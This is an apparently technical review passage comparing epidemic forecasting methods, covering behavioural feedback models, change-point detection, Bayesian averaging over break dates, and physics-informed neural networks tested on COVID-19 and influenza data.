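*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three ways of representing behaviour during the first wave in nine places, including Chicago, Madrid, Jakarta and Bogotá. In one model, susceptible people move into a cautious group as deaths rise and gradually move back. A second divides the transmission rate β by a quantity that grows with recent and cumulative deaths. The third infers contacts from Google's mobility data and assumes that mobility will stay at its latest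 level, so it has no feedback from the epidemic to behaviour.

Each week they refitted the models and forecast deaths for the next four weeks. The table pools the results from all nine places and compares them with a last-value baseline.

| Model | Median relative WIS | Forecasts better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| β divided by deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

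The models' ranking varied between places. The mobility model had the best median score in six of the nine places, though its lead over the cautious-group model was statistically significant in only three. In Bogotá, where mobility had dropped before cases and deaths rose, the mobility model did worse than the baseline. The model closest to β₀/(1 + kD) came last in the pooled ranking. Gozzi and colleagues attribute the cautious-group model's lead over it to a more flexible response.

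All three models also did better than a single growth curve and a combination of two growth curves. The two-curve model is the study's closest comparison to a multi-phase model, but it has no susceptible or infected groups, so the three models' better performance is only weak evidence of how they would compare with SIR models that have change points.

Models with similar forecasts sometimes described the epidemic very differently. For Santiago de Chile, R₀ was estimated at 4.2 with the mobility model, and at 1.9 and 1.8 with the two feedback models. Accurate forecasts over four weeks are therefore weak evidence that a model represents behaviour correctly.

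Hong and colleagues forecast further ahead, using a model in which the share of people who keep their distance grows when distancing is worthwhile. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common infection is and on what others do. They fitted the model to 120 days of infections, estimated from hospital data, in four US states in the first year of the pandemic. In Texas, Arizona and California, its median error for 60- and 90-day forecasts was 31% to 56% lower than that of a seasonal model without behaviour. In Colorado it was not clearly more accurate, because the seasonal model produced a second wave even without behaviour.

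The seasonal model was easy to beat because it included no social distancing. Hong and colleagues also set the date of peak seasonal transmission separately for each climate, from 20 December in Colorado to 20 February in Texas and Arizona. They chose these dates years after the winter in question, so hindsight may have influenced them.

### Estimating the response before the first turn

A feedback model would be most valuable before the first peak, but the data at that stage show almost no sign of the behavioural response. In the earlier example, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the plateau from 3 deaths per million a day to 6. When deaths first reach 0.3 per million, however, they reflect infections from three weeks before, when hardly anyone had died. Deaths are then growing at 0.148 per day with k = 0.5 and 0.149 per day with k = 0.25, a difference too small to detect in real data.

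Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, tested parameter estimation on 100 simulated epidemics. They generated daily deaths from SEIRb with random variation in transmission, then fitted the same model to the first 60 days (before the first wave peaked), 120 days (after that wave had ended) or 365 days. Estimates of β₀ were good for all three periods. Estimates of how strongly and how quickly people responded were unreliable at 60 days, even though the fitted model had the right structure and the death counts were exact.

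The table shows the error in forecasts of deaths over the following year, relative to the feedback model fitted to 60 days of deaths.

| Data available | Feedback, deaths only | Feedback, deaths and contacts | Constant β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | reference | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| 120 days | 36% lower | 79% lower | 93% higher |
| 365 days | 82% lower | 82% lower | 36% lower |

Before the first peak, the constant-β model forecast slightly better than the model that had generated the data, because it had fewer parameters to estimate. After the peak, it did far worse. Data on people's contacts helped most at 120 days, but Osi and Ghaffarzadegan assumed that contact rates were measured exactly, and mobility data only approximate them.

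In simulations by Ward and colleagues, models in which behaviour responds to cases predicted the timing and size of later waves once the first turn had passed. Ward and colleagues call the response "alarm" and write the transmission rate as β(1 − a), where a rises from 0 towards 1 as average cases over the past 14 or 30 days increase. For each of three alarm curves, they simulated 50 epidemics in a population of one million, fitted models to the first 50 days and projected the next 50. A model with constant β instead averaged transmission over the first wave and projected slow, continuing growth.

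Ward and colleagues chose settings that produced a clear peak in the first 50 days and another afterwards, so the models were fitted to data that already showed people responding. They also simulated the epidemics from alarm models. The intervals around the alarm projections did not widen with the horizon, because the alarm curve allows only certain shapes of epidemic. With real data, where nobody knows the right curve, such intervals would probably be too narrow.

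A forecaster who cannot yet estimate k could take a prior range for it from places where the epidemic began earlier. But Osi and Ghaffarzadegan caution that estimates of behaviour from one region may not transfer easily to another.

### Whether the response stays the same

After the first turn, an estimate of the response helps only if people keep responding in the same way, and in New York City they apparently did not. Ward and colleagues fitted the two waves separately and found that alarm reached very high levels in spring 2020 with relatively few cases, but rose only slightly in the wave that began that October, even with more cases. Some of the difference may be an artefact, since restrictions left over from the first wave were already holding transmission down. Still, a forecaster who used the first-wave curve in the autumn would have expected a much stronger reaction than occurred.

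*Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a dissertation from Virginia Tech, also finds that sensitivity to risk varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination coverage and signs of fatigue or changing social norms. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) adds habituation to the response to new cases. Its model fitted COVID-19 data from seven regions, including England, Tokyo and Florida, better than a baseline model and one driven by mobility. This comparison tested fit, and a forecaster would still have to predict how fast people will become habituated.

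In the simple formula, fatigue that halves k doubles the plateau. If vaccines cut the risk of death from an infection to a fifth and people still respond only to deaths, the plateau stays at 3 deaths per million a day, but infections settle at five times their former level until immunity brings them down. Because k covers official rules as well as private caution, a new government with different priorities could also change it abruptly, even if the disease stayed the same.

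The estimated response can also change as more data arrive. Hong and colleagues' parameter estimates for California implied a single large peak when based on 90 days of data, but a series of shrinking waves when based on 120 or 150 days. The kind of response also changed in Texas and Arizona, and only Colorado's stayed the same. These shifts may reflect real changes in behaviour or imprecise estimates, and hospital data alone are not enough to tell which.

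### Breaks that feedback cannot foresee

A new variant changes transmission from outside the feedback loop. If it raises β₀/γ from 2.5 to 4, the plateau doubles from 3 to 6 deaths per million a day, the same effect as halving k. Gozzi and colleagues warn that a more transmissible strain, or an error in reporting, can look like a change in behaviour in a feedback model. Their test covers only the first wave, and Rahmandad and colleagues stopped collecting forecasts in March 2021, before Delta had much effect in the United States. The favourable results therefore come from a period when variants mattered little.

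Governments tend to act when deaths rise, so their orders are partly predictable, but a feedback model can't predict the exact date or strength of a particular order. Hong and colleagues leave mandates out of their model. It missed the timing and height of the winter peak in California, and they suggest that policy differences across the state may be one reason.

*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds policy to the model as a separate input. It multiplies a basic transmission rate by three factors, for official restrictions, media coverage and voluntary compliance. A small neural network learns compliance from case data, with compliance constrained to change gradually and never fall as risk rises.

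To test how it handles a change of policy, the model was trained on 20 days with at most mild restrictions, and a strict lockdown was then introduced on day 21. The table compares the model's errors over the next two weeks with its errors under ordinary conditions. The models it was compared with include a purely statistical neural network and an SIR-type model whose transmission rate drops at a known date.

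| Model | Ordinary error | Error under lockdown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-BiLEM | 7.12 | 10.9 | 53% |
| SIR-type model with a policy step | 9.95 | 21.9 | 120% |
| Neural network | 7.32 | 90.9 | 1,142% |

The neural network's huge increase is the least informative comparison, because that network had no explicit way to represent a lockdown. The model with a policy step, in effect a two-phase model, is a fairer comparison, and SL-BiLEM had half its error. In ordinary tests on three small outbreaks, SL-BiLEM came first on a cruise ship and in a British boarding school, and a close second in a group of Illinois schools, behind an SIR-type model that simply cut transmission once cases passed a threshold.

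Wang and colleagues also tested whether compliance learned from one part of the Illinois data still worked for later periods. Reusing it raised the error by 20% in a nearby period and by 58% in a more distant one, compared with refitting the model. Even so, reusing it was more accurate than ignoring compliance, which raised the error by 132%.

The lockdown test does not show that SL-BiLEM can predict a break, because Wang and colleagues gave it the date and strictness of the lockdown. Its assumption that restrictions reduce transmission in proportion to their strictness let it extrapolate from mild measures to severe ones.

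## Simulation tests with known change points

Nobody records the day transmission changes in a real epidemic, so Dehning and colleagues and Küchenhoff and colleagues could not determine which of them had dated Germany's turning point correctly. In a simulation, researchers choose the date and size of the change, generate case counts from them, and test how well a method recovers both. They can also simulate epidemics without a change to measure how often the method detects one that didn't happen and how much accuracy it loses by allowing for one.

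Reducing false alarms usually makes detection slower. Lin and colleagues, for example, counted two consecutive days above their model's 97.5th percentile as a warning. The table varies the number of consecutive days required, assuming that errors on different days are independent and that half of all days exceed that percentile after transmission rises.

| Days in a row required | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait for a warning after a real rise |
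|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 days | 2 days |
| 2 | 1,640 days | 6 days |
| 3 | 65,640 days | 14 days |

In real data, a backlog or a large cluster can push up several days together, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

### Averaging over possible dates

A forecaster who knows only roughly when a break occurred can make a separate forecast for each candidate date and average them. In Bayesian model averaging, the combined forecast is

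Σ wₖmₖ, with wₖ proportional to πₖ × p(data | k),

where mₖ is the forecast if the break came on date k, πₖ is the prior probability of that date, and p(data | k) is how probable the observed data would be in that case.

Suppose cases have been growing by 10% a day and a lockdown changes the rate on one of the next four days, each equally likely. Measured growth on those days is +12%, +4%, −3% and −8%, each with a standard error of 5 points. The forecaster's prior for the new rate is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true rate changes to −5% on day 3.

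| First day of the new rate | Weight after four days | Estimated new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2% | +1.2% |
| Day 2 | 35% | −2.2% |
| Day 3 | 61% | −4.9% |
| Day 4 | 3% | −6.4% |

The averaged estimate is −3.9% a day, compared with −4.9% for a forecaster who knows the date of the change. Day 2 keeps a third of the weight because growth of 4% is about equally far from the old and new rates. With a larger break or less noise, nearly all the weight would soon go to the correct date.

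### The value of knowing the date

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, measured how much it helps to know when a break happens. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, on simulated series with one break each. In the main test, each series has 30 pairs of inputs and outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise, and the weights change to unrelated values at the break. The network predicts each output from the pairs before it, without retraining.

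During training, the break came at a random point between the 10th and 20th pairs. For the test, Dudley and colleagues fixed it after the 12th pair and averaged the errors over 5,000 series. They compared four versions of the network, which differed only in the information they received about when the break occurred.

| Information received | Before the break | First prediction after it | Afterwards |
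|---|---|---|---|
| None | Less accurate | Error almost ten times the no-data level | Recovers after several observations |
| Range of possible dates | Less accurate | Error almost ten times the no-data level | Recovers after several observations |
| Exact date, once the break has happened | Less accurate | Error almost ten times the no-data level | Matches the version with advance notice from the next prediction |
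| Exact date in advance | Most accurate | Error about equal to the no-data level | Improves as new data arrive |

The no-data level is the error of a forecaster who has seen no observations from the current regime. Advance notice does not reveal the new weights, so it cannot push the error below that level, but it stops the network from applying the old weights with confidence. It also helps before the break, because the other versions hedge as soon as a break becomes possible, which makes their forecasts worse while the old regime still holds.

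The version with no information did as well as the one with a range of dates only because it had learned the range from its training series. A forecaster in a real epidemic has no training series that reveal this range, and must also allow for the possibility that nothing will change. Every test series contained exactly one break, so the results do not show how often these networks would treat a series without a break as if it had one.

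Dudley and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate the Bayesian average as closely as desired. In the experiments, the version given a range of dates came close to this average, and the version given advance notice came close to a calculation that used only data from the current regime. The gaps between the versions therefore mostly reflect the information each was given, rather than poor training.

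In another test, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. The network with advance notice learned to use this relationship, so data from before the break helped it predict data after it. An epidemic forecaster does something similar when using the effect of an earlier lockdown as a prior for the next one.

These series are much simpler than epidemics, and in the main test the observations do not depend on one another. Dudley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with series in which each value depends on the previous one, as case counts do. The version with advance notice again recovered fastest, and the version given the date afterwards then caught up immediately.

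### Policy changes in Thailand

Dudley and colleagues then applied the idea to infectious disease data from Thailand for 1980 to 2021. They cut the data into episodes of 30 observations around known policy changes and used an existing forecasting model without retraining it. For each target episode, the model received the other episodes as examples, including ones for different diseases, and forecast the next three observations.

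Encoding the distance to the policy change reduced the average error by about 25% at the worst-affected forecast origins. These origins came shortly before the change, so a three-step forecast started in the old regime and ended in the new one. The advantage faded after the change, as the new regime became easier to infer from recent data.

Every version also received an indicator of whether the policy was expected to push cases up or down. The 25% therefore measures only the benefit of adding the date for a forecaster who already knows that a change is coming and in which direction. A forecaster who misjudged the direction might gain nothing from the date. The examples could also include episodes later than the target, which nobody would have had at the time. Still, policy dates are often public in advance, so a real forecaster could use them.

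### An ensemble of Hawkes and SEIR models

When forecasters don't know in advance that transmission will change, combining different models might offer some protection. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* tests this by averaging a Hawkes model and an SEIR model (the SIR model with an extra group for people who are infected but not yet infectious). Transmission drifts over time in both models, and their weights in the average depend only on how well each predicted the latest day's cases.

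The study simulates one epidemic for each of three scenarios, fits the models to the first 79 days and forecasts the next three weeks:

- In scenario A, transmission changes smoothly.
- In scenario B, β drops from 0.35 to 0.10 on day 41, then starts to rise on day 80, just as the forecast begins, and reaches 0.29 by day 93.
- In scenario C, a Hawkes model generates the cases, and R falls gradually from 1.5 to 0.8 well before the forecast.

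The table gives the root mean squared error of the case forecasts, followed by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. Lower values are better for both.

| Scenario | Hawkes | SEIR | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.7 / 8.3 | 12.0 / 12.2 | 11.6 / 8.2 |
| B | 15.0 / 8.4 | 16.5 / 10.2 | 15.7 / 9.1 |
| C | 3.5 / 2.0 | 3.5 / 2.1 | 3.5 / 2.0 |

In scenario A, the better single model depended on the score, and the ensemble slightly beat both. In scenario B, neither single model predicted the surge, so averaging them could not help much. Their 95% intervals still contained every daily count because they were wide.

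The earlier drop in scenario B was also hard to follow, because the prior favoured a step size of 0.1, and at that size the drop is about 12 standard deviations in one day. Over the fitted period, the SEIR model's error was 11.5 cases a day, compared with 7.1 for the Hawkes model and 7.6 for the ensemble.

In Scenario C, a Hawkes model generated the data, so the SEIR model had the wrong structure. The SEIR model still forecast cases about as well as the Hawkes model, but its error in R was more than four times as large. With real data, nobody can observe R directly, so a forecaster would have seen only the good case forecasts.

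These tests favor the models because reporting is perfect and immediate, and the priors for initial transmission were based on the values used in the simulation. Each scenario has only one epidemic, so small differences could also be due to chance. On real Irish data, the ensemble had the lowest error for 14 weeks of influenza in 2024, but the SEIR model had a slightly lower error than the ensemble for three weeks of COVID-19 in late 2020.

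### How soon an estimate of R shows a break

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference*, measured detection delay directly. They compared their neural network, CIRL, which estimates R from recent cases and the date, with two widely used methods. EpiEstim assumes that R is constant within a sliding window (seven days in this comparison), and EpiNow2 assumes that R changes smoothly.

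Each test used 100 simulated outbreaks that started with two infected people. One test had a single abrupt change in R, and another had a sharp drop followed by a rebound. A third repeated the drop and rebound but replaced some reports with zeros, more often before the peak than after it. The table gives the median delay in time steps, followed by the median error in R.

| Method | One break | Two breaks | Two breaks, missing reports |
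|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 1 / 0.38 | 1 / 0.48 | 5 / 0.51 |
| EpiEstim | 6 / 0.36 | 6 / 0.40 | 6 / 0.83 |
| EpiNow2 | 8 / 0.35 | 47 / 0.45 | 52 / 0.57 |

With complete reports, CIRL was five steps faster than EpiEstim and only slightly less accurate overall. With missing reports, it was only one step faster, but its estimates of R were much more accurate than EpiEstim's. An older neural network, UDENet, missed the change in 97 of 100 outbreaks even with complete reports.

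However, CIRL might take longer than its measured delay of one step to detect a break in real time. Yu and colleagues trained the network on the same series in which they measured the delay, and the date is one of its inputs, so its estimate for the day of the break could reflect later data. EpiEstim's window contains no later data, so its six-step delay is closer to what a forecaster would experience.

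The results also depend on how detection is defined. Yu and colleagues count a break as detected when the estimate of R first crosses 1, so a fall from 3 to 1.5 would not count, although it would greatly change a forecast. An estimate that crosses too early gets a negative delay. With missing reports, at least a quarter of EpiEstim's crossings came nine or more steps before the break, but neither its missed-break rate of zero nor its median delay of six steps reflects these false alarms.

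Changes to CIRL's design show the same tradeoff between speed and noise. Removing the component that encodes the date cut the median delay with missing reports from five steps to three but raised the error in R from 0.51 to 0.72. When Yu and colleagues replaced the part of the model that allows for false zeros with a standard Poisson model, the estimate of R crossed 1 typically ten steps before the break.

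CIRL missed the single break in one of the 100 outbreaks. That outbreak never had more than four cases a day, and more than half its days had none. CIRL's estimate of R stayed flat, while EpiEstim's varied between about 0.5 and 3. Parag and Donnelly's work on resurgence implies that, with so few cases, a change in R is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

### Prior ranges when nothing changes

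A simulation with no change point can isolate how much a forecast depends on the fitting method and the prior. In *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025) simulated an SEIR epidemic with constant parameters and fitted the same model in three ways. Two fits were Bayesian, one with uniform priors from 0 to 25 on the rates and the other with very wide normal priors centred on the true values. The third was frequentist and used least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise the squared errors, within the same limits of 0 to 25. The table shows the mean error of ten-day forecasts, in cases per day.

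| Days of data | Uniform priors | Normal priors | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69 | 59 | 27 |
| 60 | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| 70 | 7 | 6 | 197 |
| 80 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| 90 | 5 | 7 | 35 |

Least squares did best before the peak but failed badly just after it, with 70 days of data. It estimated β at 16.2 and γ at 9.5, when the true values were 0.5 and 0.25, and its 95% intervals contained none of the ten outcomes.

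The least-squares search probably got stuck, so its failure is not good evidence for the value of priors. With uniform priors and normally distributed errors, the most probable parameters are the ones that minimise the squared errors within the same limits, so the search should have found values close to the Bayesian estimates. Karami and colleagues mention convergence problems. Switching between the two vague priors made little difference in this simulation.

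A second simulated epidemic, with β = 0.375 and γ = 0.25, shows how a poor estimate of β can go unnoticed until transmission changes. After 90 days, the Bayesian fit with uniform priors estimated β as 19.2 and γ as 13.7, but its ten-day forecasts were off by only about five cases a day. The wrong parameters, including a longer period before people become infectious, together gave an early growth rate of 9.9% a day, close to the true rate of 9.3%.

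If a lockdown halves β early in the epidemic, cases fall by 5.2% a day in the true model and 7.3% a day in the fitted one, so after four weeks their case numbers differ by a factor of 1.8. A prior that kept γ within a medically plausible range would have prevented this error, but it would hardly have changed the forecast before the lockdown.

Priors mattered much more for real data from San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, again with a model that held β constant. Karami and colleagues compared uniform priors on the rates with normal priors centred at the midpoints of the same ranges. From the first 25 days of data, which ended a week before the peak, they forecast the next 30 days. The mean error was 8,127 cases a day with uniform priors and 706 with normal priors.

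The estimated share of infections reported was 74% with uniform priors on the rates and 1% with normal priors, even though both fits used the same uniform prior for that share. At 1%, infecting all 550,000 residents would produce only about 5,500 reported cases, so the model predicted that the epidemic would run out of susceptible people almost immediately. The city actually reported 2,319 cases on the peak day alone.

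The normal priors therefore gave the smaller error but not a good forecast, since neither fit's 95% intervals contained any of the 30 outcomes. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most the number of cases that occur, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. With five more days of data, both fits estimated a reporting rate of 3%, and their errors were almost identical.

### Gradual breaks and imperfect reports

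Most of these simulations make breaks easier to find than they are in practice, where varying reporting delays blur them. Suppose growth in infections drops from 10% to −5% a day at a lockdown, and reporting delays are spread evenly between 5 and 15 days. Growth in reported cases stays at 10% until day 5 after the lockdown, falls to about 2% by day 10, reaches zero around day 12 and settles at −5% on day 15. A model fitted with an abrupt break in the growth of reported cases could place it anywhere between day 5 and day 15.

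One remedy is to reconstruct the infections behind the reports before estimating R. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski do this in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026), using a delay distribution they treat as known. The most recent estimates are unstable because many of the latest infections do not yet appear in the data, so their method penalises changes in R more heavily the closer they are to the present. This steadies the estimates but favours those with no recent change, which are wrong immediately after a break.

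Some delay remains even with better data. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) simulates an epidemic that researchers follow through repeated antibody surveys instead of case reports. In 100 simulations, β jumps once without warning. The surveys measure past infection directly but β only indirectly, through how infections change over time, so the estimate of β is poor for a while after the jump.

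Reporting can also change during an epidemic. *Hybrid Modeling of Regional COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in the U.S* (2021) includes simulated SIR epidemics with known change points and a share of unreported infections that falls over time. A method evaluated only with constant reporting could wrongly detect a new phase when increased testing raises reported cases.

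## Retrospective tests on past epidemics

Retrospective tests use real epidemics, in which lockdowns, shifts in behaviour and changes in testing overlap, whereas a simulation contains only the kinds of change its designers thought to include. The weakness of retrospective tests is that researchers already know how the epidemic unfolded, which can influence their choice of forecast date, settings and competing models.

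Nguyen and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison by testing one-phase and two-phase versions of the same neural network on Italy's first wave of COVID-19. The two-phase version, MP-PINN, had a much lower error in long-range forecasts, but that result depends heavily on what they assumed about the second phase.

### How a physics-informed network forecasts

An ordinary neural network trained on 35 days of cases can fit them, but its training doesn't determine how the curve should continue. A physics-informed neural network is also trained to satisfy known equations, here those of the SIR model. MP-PINN uses one network for the number of susceptible people and another for the number infected, each with the date as its input. The rest of the population N counts as recovered.

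Training minimises the sum of two errors. One is the data loss, the average squared gap between the networks' curves and the data over the T₀ training days:

(1/T₀) Σ [(Ŝ(t) − S(t))² + (Î(t) − I(t))²],

where Ŝ and Î are the networks' values. The other is a penalty for departing from the SIR equations. For the infected curve on a day in phase p, the penalty is

(dÎ/dt − βₚŜÎ/N + γₚÎ)²,

and the susceptible curve has a matching term. If the infected curve rises by 50 people on a day when the equation implies a rise of 40, that day contributes 10², or 100. The penalty covers the forecast period as well as the training period, so the equations shape the curve even where there are no data. The single-phase version uses the same β and γ every day, while MP-PINN switches from β₁ and γ₁ to β₂ and γ₂ when the second phase begins.

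The model also has to estimate β and γ. Nguyen and colleagues first fit an ordinary SIR model to the training data, which gives initial estimates β₀ and γ₀. Further networks then adjust these estimates within limits:

βₚ = β₀ (a + b tanh(z)),

where z is the output of a network that receives the infection counts from the training period. Because tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, βₚ stays between β₀(a − b) and β₀(a + b). The modeller chooses a, which sets the centre of the range, and b, which sets its width. The formula for γ has the same form, with its own a and b. The table shows the ranges in the Italian test.

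| | Single-phase version | MP-PINN, first phase | MP-PINN, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.4 to 1.6 × β₀ | 0.4 to 1.6 × β₀ | 0.001 to 1.999 × β₀ |
| γ | γ₀ exactly | 0.99 to 1.01 × γ₀ | 1 to 3 × γ₀ |

These limits exclude every value outside them, whereas the bell-shaped priors in the German study only made distant values unlikely. The second phase has wider ranges because Nguyen and colleagues reason that an expert should be less certain about a phase without data.

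### One phase against two in Italy

The test covers 21 Italian regions over 132 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the models on data from 5 March to 8 April 2020 and forecast the remaining 97 days, up to 14 July. They counted people officially positive on each day as the infected group, and recoveries and deaths together as the recovered group. For simplicity, they started the second phase in every region on 8 May, 30 days after training ended.

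Italy imposed its national lockdown on 10 March and began easing it on 4 May. The sharpest policy change therefore came in the first week of the training data, and the second phase began just after the easing began.

The table gives the sMAPE of each model's forecasts. The plain neural network has no SIR penalty.

| Model | Days 1–30 | Days 31–97 | All 97 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 0.346 | 0.800 | 0.660 |
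| Plain neural network | 0.349 | 1.566 | 1.190 |
| Single-phase network | 0.197 | 0.993 | 0.747 |
| MP-PINN | 0.208 | 0.683 | 0.536 |

In the first 30 days, before the second phase starts, the single-phase network is slightly more accurate than MP-PINN. After that, MP-PINN's error is 31% lower, with an sMAPE of 0.683 compared with 0.993. Even the best of these long-range forecasts was far off, since a forecast that was always double the true value would have an sMAPE close to 0.683. One that was always triple the true value would have an sMAPE of roughly 0.993.

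The plain SIR model, which has one phase and no neural network, had a long-range error of 0.800. Adding a single-phase network improved short-range forecasts but made long-range ones worse. About three fifths of MP-PINN's long-range improvement over the single-phase network only makes up for that loss. MP-PINN's long-range error was 15% lower than the SIR model's.

### What determines the second phase

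The model is trained without data from the second phase. For any values of β₂ and γ₂, the SIR equations have a solution that continues from the end of the first phase. The networks can follow that solution closely, so the penalty can be small for any pair. The training data therefore do little to determine β₂ and γ₂, and the result depends mostly on the parameter ranges and on where the optimisation starts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that β and γ in later phases are hard to estimate without prior knowledge.

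If z stays near zero, the second phase uses β₀ and 2γ₀, the centres of the ranges for β and γ. Since γ cannot fall below its original estimate, γ₀, this is a strong assumption that active cases will disappear faster. It also fits poorly with the paper's reason for using phases, because lockdowns and other policies mainly change β, the rate at which people infect each other.

Still, a forecaster in April 2020 could have defended a higher γ without hindsight. Suppose everyone stays on the official list of active cases for exactly 30 days. If new cases have been growing by 5% a day, most people on the list joined recently, and only 1.4% of the list leaves each day. Once new cases have been falling by 3% a day for a month, 5.1% leaves each day. A value of γ estimated while cases are growing is therefore too low for the decline, though this argument doesn't determine how much to raise it.

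The choice of factor can change the forecast substantially over 67 days. Suppose γ₀ is 0.03 per day and βS/N is 0.01, so a single-phase model forecasts a decline of about 2% a day. Doubling γ makes the decline 5% a day, and the forecast is 7.5 times lower by the end of the period. If 5% is correct and both forecasts start from the right level, the single-phase forecast has an average sMAPE of nearly 0.9. That is close to the 0.993 that Nguyen and colleagues measured, so a shifted range for γ could by itself produce an improvement as large as theirs, although this example does not show that it did.

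### Separating the extra phase from its prior range

The paper does not separate the two effects. MP-PINN differs from the single-phase network in having a second phase, a wider range for β in that phase and a higher range for γ. Nguyen and colleagues changed all three together. Further versions of the model could separate their effects:

| Version | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Two phases, with γ in the second centred on γ₀ | The extra phase without the upward shift in γ |
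| Two phases, with β unchanged and only γ free to rise | The recovery range without a change in transmission |
| Ordinary SIR model with γ doubled on 8 May | The result of the same assumption without a neural network |

If the last version matched MP-PINN, the network would contribute little to the forecasts. If the first version did no better than a single-phase model, the benefit would come from the assumption about γ, and the model would need an equally good assumption in the next epidemic. Moving the start of the second phase and centring γ on other values would show how much the result depends on those choices.

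A fair test would also choose the ranges using one wave and then apply them to another. The 21 regions went through the same lockdown and reopening in the same months, so they are not 21 independent tests, and a factor that suited one region would tend to suit the others. Nguyen and colleagues published the model in 2024, when anyone choosing a range for γ could know that Italy's first wave had faded by July.

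The forecasts have no uncertainty intervals, so we can't calculate their coverage or WIS. Intervals should be wide in a phase whose parameters come almost entirely from prior ranges. The test also lacks a naive baseline, such as repeating the latest value. That baseline might have been hard to beat in the first month, because the number of active cases changes slowly around a peak.

### A naive baseline in London

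Rama and colleagues tested another physics-informed network on deaths in London's first wave, comparing it against a last-value baseline and a conventional mechanistic model that had the same disease stages and age groups. Their network learns in advance how an epidemic unfolds for a range of R₀ values and reporting delays. Each week, a statistical search finds the values that best match the data so far, without retraining the network. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar approach for seasonal flu.

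Both models were first tried on simulated epidemics in which R₀ never changed. The table gives the weighted interval score (WIS) for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, divided by the baseline's, and the coverage of 90% intervals.

| Test | WIS, network | WIS, mechanistic | Coverage, network | Coverage, mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R₀ = 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, R₀ = 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
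| London, 2020 | 2.63 | 3.88 | 39% | 44% |

Both models were much more accurate than the baseline while transmission stayed constant, but much less accurate than it in London. Around the peak, they forecast about twice the actual number of deaths one week ahead and four to seven times the actual number three or four weeks ahead.

The prior range was part of the problem. Both models kept R₀ constant within each fit and restricted it to between 1.3 and 3, so neither could represent a lockdown that brought R below 1 while nearly everyone was still susceptible. The London forecasts were also based on deaths with an unknown reporting delay, so fixed transmission may not explain the whole difference from the simulations.

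The network improved a little when Rama and colleagues used only the latest five weeks of data. Its errors fell by 5% to 16% and the coverage of its 90% intervals rose to 62%, but its errors were still more than twice the baseline's. The mechanistic model hardly improved. The researchers also stopped giving recent weeks extra weight, so the separate effect of the shorter window is unknown.

In London, then, a model could beat a conventional fixed-parameter model by a wide margin and still be worse than no model. The same could be true of MP-PINN in Italy, where it had lower error than the SIR model.

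### Hybrids that fail

MP-PINN needs a date for the second phase. A neural network can instead vary the rates continuously, but the extra freedom creates other problems. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several combinations of neural networks and epidemic models that fail.

The first models tested were neural ODEs, in which a network learns how fast each group changes instead of using the SIR equations. Given the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic, these models fitted that part almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest. They failed even with complete data on susceptible, infected and recovered people, so missing data were not the cause. Training a related model to reconstruct the past as well as predict the future did not fix its forecasts either.

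Physics-informed penalties worked better. On simulated SIR epidemics, the forecasts were accurate even when the network was given data on only the infected group. In an SIRS model, where recovered people can lose their immunity and become susceptible again, the forecasts were accurate with data on all three groups but deteriorated with data on infections alone. MP-PINN avoided this difficulty in Italy because its data included recoveries and its equations assumed lasting immunity, but it might not avoid it over several waves.

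The last design used the SIRS equations but let networks learn the rates. It forecast simulated SIRS epidemics well from infection counts alone but failed on real flu data with several waves. Su and colleagues attribute this to hidden influences, such as seasonality and waning immunity, whose effects cannot be separated using infection counts. Pollicott and colleagues' proof points to the same problem. A model free to vary β can fit almost any past curve, so a good fit is little evidence of what β will be in the future.

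### Continuous rates in EpiNode

Su and colleagues' own model, EpiNode, tries to avoid these failures by splitting the infection series into three parts: a slow trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder. Each part drives its own network. The combined output sets β, γ and the rate at which immunity wanes, and the SIRS equations turn those rates into a forecast. For β, the formula is

β(t) = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × u(t),

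where u(t) lies between 0 and 1. Like MP-PINN, EpiNode confines its rates to a prior range. But its range stays the same throughout, and the rates can move every day without a change point.

EpiNode's forecasts still depend on an assumption about the future. Beyond the last observation, EpiNode extends the recent trend as a straight line, repeats the seasonal pattern and sets the remainder to its past average. It then calculates the rates in the forecast from these extended series. Like a single-phase model, it would not account for a new variant that had not yet affected the trend.

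The table shows the root mean squared error of its forecasts and that of the best competing model on each dataset.

| Data | EpiNode | Best competitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated SIRS, constant rates | 0.0022 | 0.0046 | 52% |
| Simulated SIRS, seasonal rates | 0.0195 | 0.0247 | 21% |
| Simulated, lasting immunity | 0.0223 | 0.0305 | 27% |
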